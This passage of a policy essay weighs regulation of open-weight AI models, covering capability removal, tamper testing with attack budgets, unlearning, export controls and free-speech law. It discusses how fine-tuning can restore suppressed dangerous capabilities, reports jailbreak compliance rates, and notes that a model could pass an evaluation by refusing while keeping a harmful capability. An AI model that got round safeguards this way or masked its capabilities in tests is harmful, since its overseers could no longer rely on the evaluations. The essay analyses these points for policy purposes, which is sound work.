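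They oppose prohibition, but their argument leaves room for a testing requirement and perhaps for a narrow removal requirement. They discuss cyberattacks but never mention biological weapons, where their argument is weaker. Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when a developer can correct a mistake or when the first mistake is small, but neither would be true of an engineered pandemic.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control.

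He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help somebody weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wanted testing to settle the question, with compulsory checks for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also supported chip export controls and action against industrial-scale distillation of other companies' models.

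Amodei noted approvingly that recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also mentioned promising research on modular training as a way to make open models safer. But in the main text of his reply, he doesn't set a pass mark or specify whether testers should fine-tune the model. Those details would determine how close his proposal is to a removal requirement. If testers fine-tuned every open-weight model and officials blocked any that then scored above 50, a developer with a highly capable model would have to remove the capability or keep the weights private.

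Critics saw the condition as a ban in effect, and *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) argues that advocating it is the same as advocating a ban. Writing in Techdirt (2026), Mike Masnick accepts that safety testing matters but warns that compulsory testing can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He also asks why Amodei needs a crackdown on distillation, since a test would catch a dangerous capability however the model acquired it.

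The question about distillation is a good one for preventing misuse, but Amodei proposes it mainly to slow the Chinese government's progress in AI. Masnick's point about cost applies more to evaluators, lawyers and paperwork than to computing. The €25,000 cost of attacking the example model is about 0.1% of the €27 million cost of training it. A law that exempted weaker models would spare most small developers even that cost.

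### Who would gain from each position

Restrictions on cheap open models would help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and was heading for a stock-market listing that might value it at a trillion dollars, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks and other critics warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. OpenAI and Google also depend mostly on closed models, but both appear on the longer list of signatories to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after it signed.

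The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that the US government allows it to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25% surcharge. Amodei wants to stop such sales. Cloud companies earn money from hosting models that others paid to train, and startups save money by building on them. Chinese developers benefit if programmers elsewhere come to depend on their models.

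Rules on use and distribution would benefit developers by shifting work to hosts and sellers, while a removal requirement would bring business to outside evaluators. These interests are good reasons to check a company's evidence closely, but they don't show which position is right. Anthropic's testing proposal would also apply to its own models, and anyone with the weights can repeat the experiments behind the claim that tampering can restore a capability.

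### Would removal do what a law assumed?

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen and colleagues show that removing information from a model's weights doesn't guarantee that it stays out of the outputs, and that information kept out of the outputs may still be in the weights. They wrote the paper partly to correct the idea, which a lawmaker might hold, that a developer can delete dangerous knowledge much as a company deletes a customer's file.

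A developer could obey a law on hazardous capabilities without making its model safe to publish. If the law required developers to remove a list of 10,000 hazardous papers, a developer could retrain its model without them, but the model might still work out some of the same conclusions from ordinary biology. If the law instead prohibited hazardous answers, a developer could block them while leaving the knowledge in the weights, where a short fine-tuning run would recover it.

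Bogen and colleagues also distinguish a model's outputs from what people do with them. A correct explanation of how a toxin works could help a doctor or a poisoner, and no change to the weights can withhold it from only the poisoner. They conclude that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control what generative models do.

This argument is strong against a law that orders developers to "unlearn" a subject, but weaker against one that specifies a result, such as a score of no more than 50 after €25,000 of varied attacks. Officials would then not have to decide whether the knowledge was absent or deeply suppressed, as long as attackers could not recover it within that budget. The score would still be a proxy for real danger, and the law would need a separate test for users who supply the missing papers themselves. A testing requirement has the same two problems because it relies on the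 same tests.

### When a standard becomes a ban

A law that required safeguards nobody could ever undo would prohibit the open release of every model above its threshold. Outside testers have confirmed so little tamper resistance that even a fairly modest standard might exclude most current methods.

A law that allows release after removal can amount to a ban if it sets the attack budget high enough. The version of the example model whose removal held had a best score of 46 after €25,000 of attacks. If the score rose by two points each time the attacker's budget doubled, it would reach 50 at €100,000 and 52 at €200,000. A law that set the budget at €100,000 would let the developer publish, but one that set it at €200,000 would not. At €1 million, the figure in the Code's security provisions, the score would be nearly 57. The developer could then publish only with a better removal method or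 a less capable model.

Supporters of a removal requirement can accept this consequence. They can argue that if nobody can make a model safe enough to publish, the law has worked as intended by keeping its weights private, just as a drug regulator refuses a drug whose dangers outweigh its benefits. The developer could still offer the model through an API and publish a weaker one. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can recall published weights the way a regulator can withdraw an approved drug, but that difference favours more caution before release.

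The reply works only if the threshold identifies dangerous models. A compute threshold alone would cover many models that are large but not dangerous, and their developers would have to prove they had removed capabilities the models never had. Lawmakers could require testing above a compute threshold and require removal only if the tests find a dangerous capability. They would also have to raise the attack budget as attacks get cheaper, preferably on a published schedule so that developers know before training which standard will apply at release.

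### The cost to medicine and cyber defence

Biological knowledge is useful to many more people than would ever misuse it. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel note in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. That knowledge could help laboratories develop new treatments. Removing it from open-weight models would most affect hospitals and researchers who cannot send confidential data to an outside company or cannot afford to.

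After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. If Zhipu had removed the model's hacking ability, Hugging Face might not have had a capable assistant.

One answer is to give defenders the full model under supervision. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models to find and fix flaws. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first, because with equal access attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching.

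That argument depends on how long closed models stay ahead of open ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models trail closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in 2025 (Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites the figures). A vetted defender therefore has several months to patch before a comparable open model appears. A small company that is not on the list of vetted defenders does not get that time, and the events at Hugging Face show that even a well-known company may not get help when it needs it.

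Vetted access is a better substitute for open access in medicine than in cyber defence. Only a few thousand specialists need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and many of them already work at institutions that check their staff, whereas almost everyone who runs a computer network needs some cyber defence. Hazardous biology is also easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge, and the damage from biological attacks is harder to repair. A removal requirement is therefore much easier to defend for biological weapons than for hacking, and lawmakers can treat the two differently.

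### Users who switch to foreign models

An American requirement to remove harmful capabilities would do little against misuse if an equally capable Chinese model remained available with those capabilities intact. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to Hugging Face figures reported by the Manhattan Institute. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably redirect users to Chinese models without slowing China's progress. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar case against rules that penalise open weights.

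Users who switched might also get weaker safeguards. In a 2025 evaluation cited by the Manhattan Institute, a US government testing centre found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals), compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures measure only refusals, so they matter more for accidental or casual misuse than for a determined attacker.

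A country can reduce the disadvantage to its own developers by applying the rule to every model on its market, as the EU does with the AI Act. Honest businesses would then have to avoid non-compliant foreign models, but people planning attacks could still download them. The safety benefit of a national rule depends on whether that country's developers would otherwise publish the most dangerous open-weight model. The rule delays attackers, perhaps by several months, if it covers a model well ahead of its foreign rivals, but very little if the model is well behind them.

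Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, with China taking part, and thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because it serves China's interests too. China's safety framework already advises developers to keep weapons data out of training. An agreement on that point would match the Chinese government's advice, but other countries would still need a way to check that Chinese developers complied.

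### Is publishing weights protected speech?

An American removal requirement would probably face a First Amendment challenge. A court would first have to decide whether publishing weights is speech. Around 2000, federal appeals courts held that the First Amendment can protect source code, which programmers use to exchange ideas. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights, unlike source code, function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights.

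Other lawyers disagree. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they model human expression. A law restricting them would then face strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment also protects companies' choices of training data and guardrail design. If he is right, an order to filter training data would intrude directly on a protected choice, whereas a law that required only a certain test result would leave that choice to the developer.

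Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* does not treat a chatbot's answers as messages from one human to another, but it accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional.

Courts would almost certainly accept preventing mass-casualty weapons as a compelling interest, so the main dispute under strict scrutiny would be whether the law was narrowly tailored. A law that covered only models found to have a dangerous capability after tampering would be easier to defend than one that covered every large model. Either law would be harder to defend if an equally dangerous foreign model were already available, because the government would have to explain what the restriction achieved.

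Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. Those protections might resemble the ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court promptly if they wanted to stop a film, and to bear the burden of proof. A model licensing office could work to similar deadlines, though it would need enough time for serious tampering tests.

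### What export controls can reach

Export controls work on things that a government can stop at a border or a company can withhold from a customer, such as chips, unpublished weights and access to a hosted model. The American export rule of January 2025 on model weights exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this exemption to restricting access to a factory while its blueprints are online. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

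The department tried a narrower control in June 2026. Khawam recounts that it told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. If a company that runs its own servers and knows its customers could not separate foreigners from Americans, a public download page could not either, so applying such a control to publication would amount to a ban on open release.

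An article on software exports in Just Security adds that identity checks would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Chip controls avoid that problem because they limit what foreign developers can train. But they slow harmless models along with dangerous ones, and they give foreign developers no reason to remove harmful capabilities from the models they still train. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes officials as having little room between controlling too little and controlling too much, and with published weights there may be almost none.

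### A safe harbour for tested releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes antitrust protection as an incentive for developers to release open-weight models. Leading American developers want a legal safe harbour that would let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without risking an antitrust case. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

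The proposal admits that the suitable range of models is narrow. A model has to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone who wants to copy the developer's best work. Capability removal could widen that range by letting a developer whose leading model fails the biology evaluation publish a version trained on filtered data. The schedule would also give the developer a commercial reason to find out which removal methods last.

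The arrangement would also create pressure to pass models, because a developer that needs to keep its legal protection and a government that wants American models in wide use would both prefer an evaluation that allows regular releases. Unless the terms require tampering tests by evaluators whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, a model could pass by refusing harmful requests even if it still had the harmful capability. Participation would be voluntary, so the terms would not bind foreign developers or American developers that had no use for the antitrust protection.
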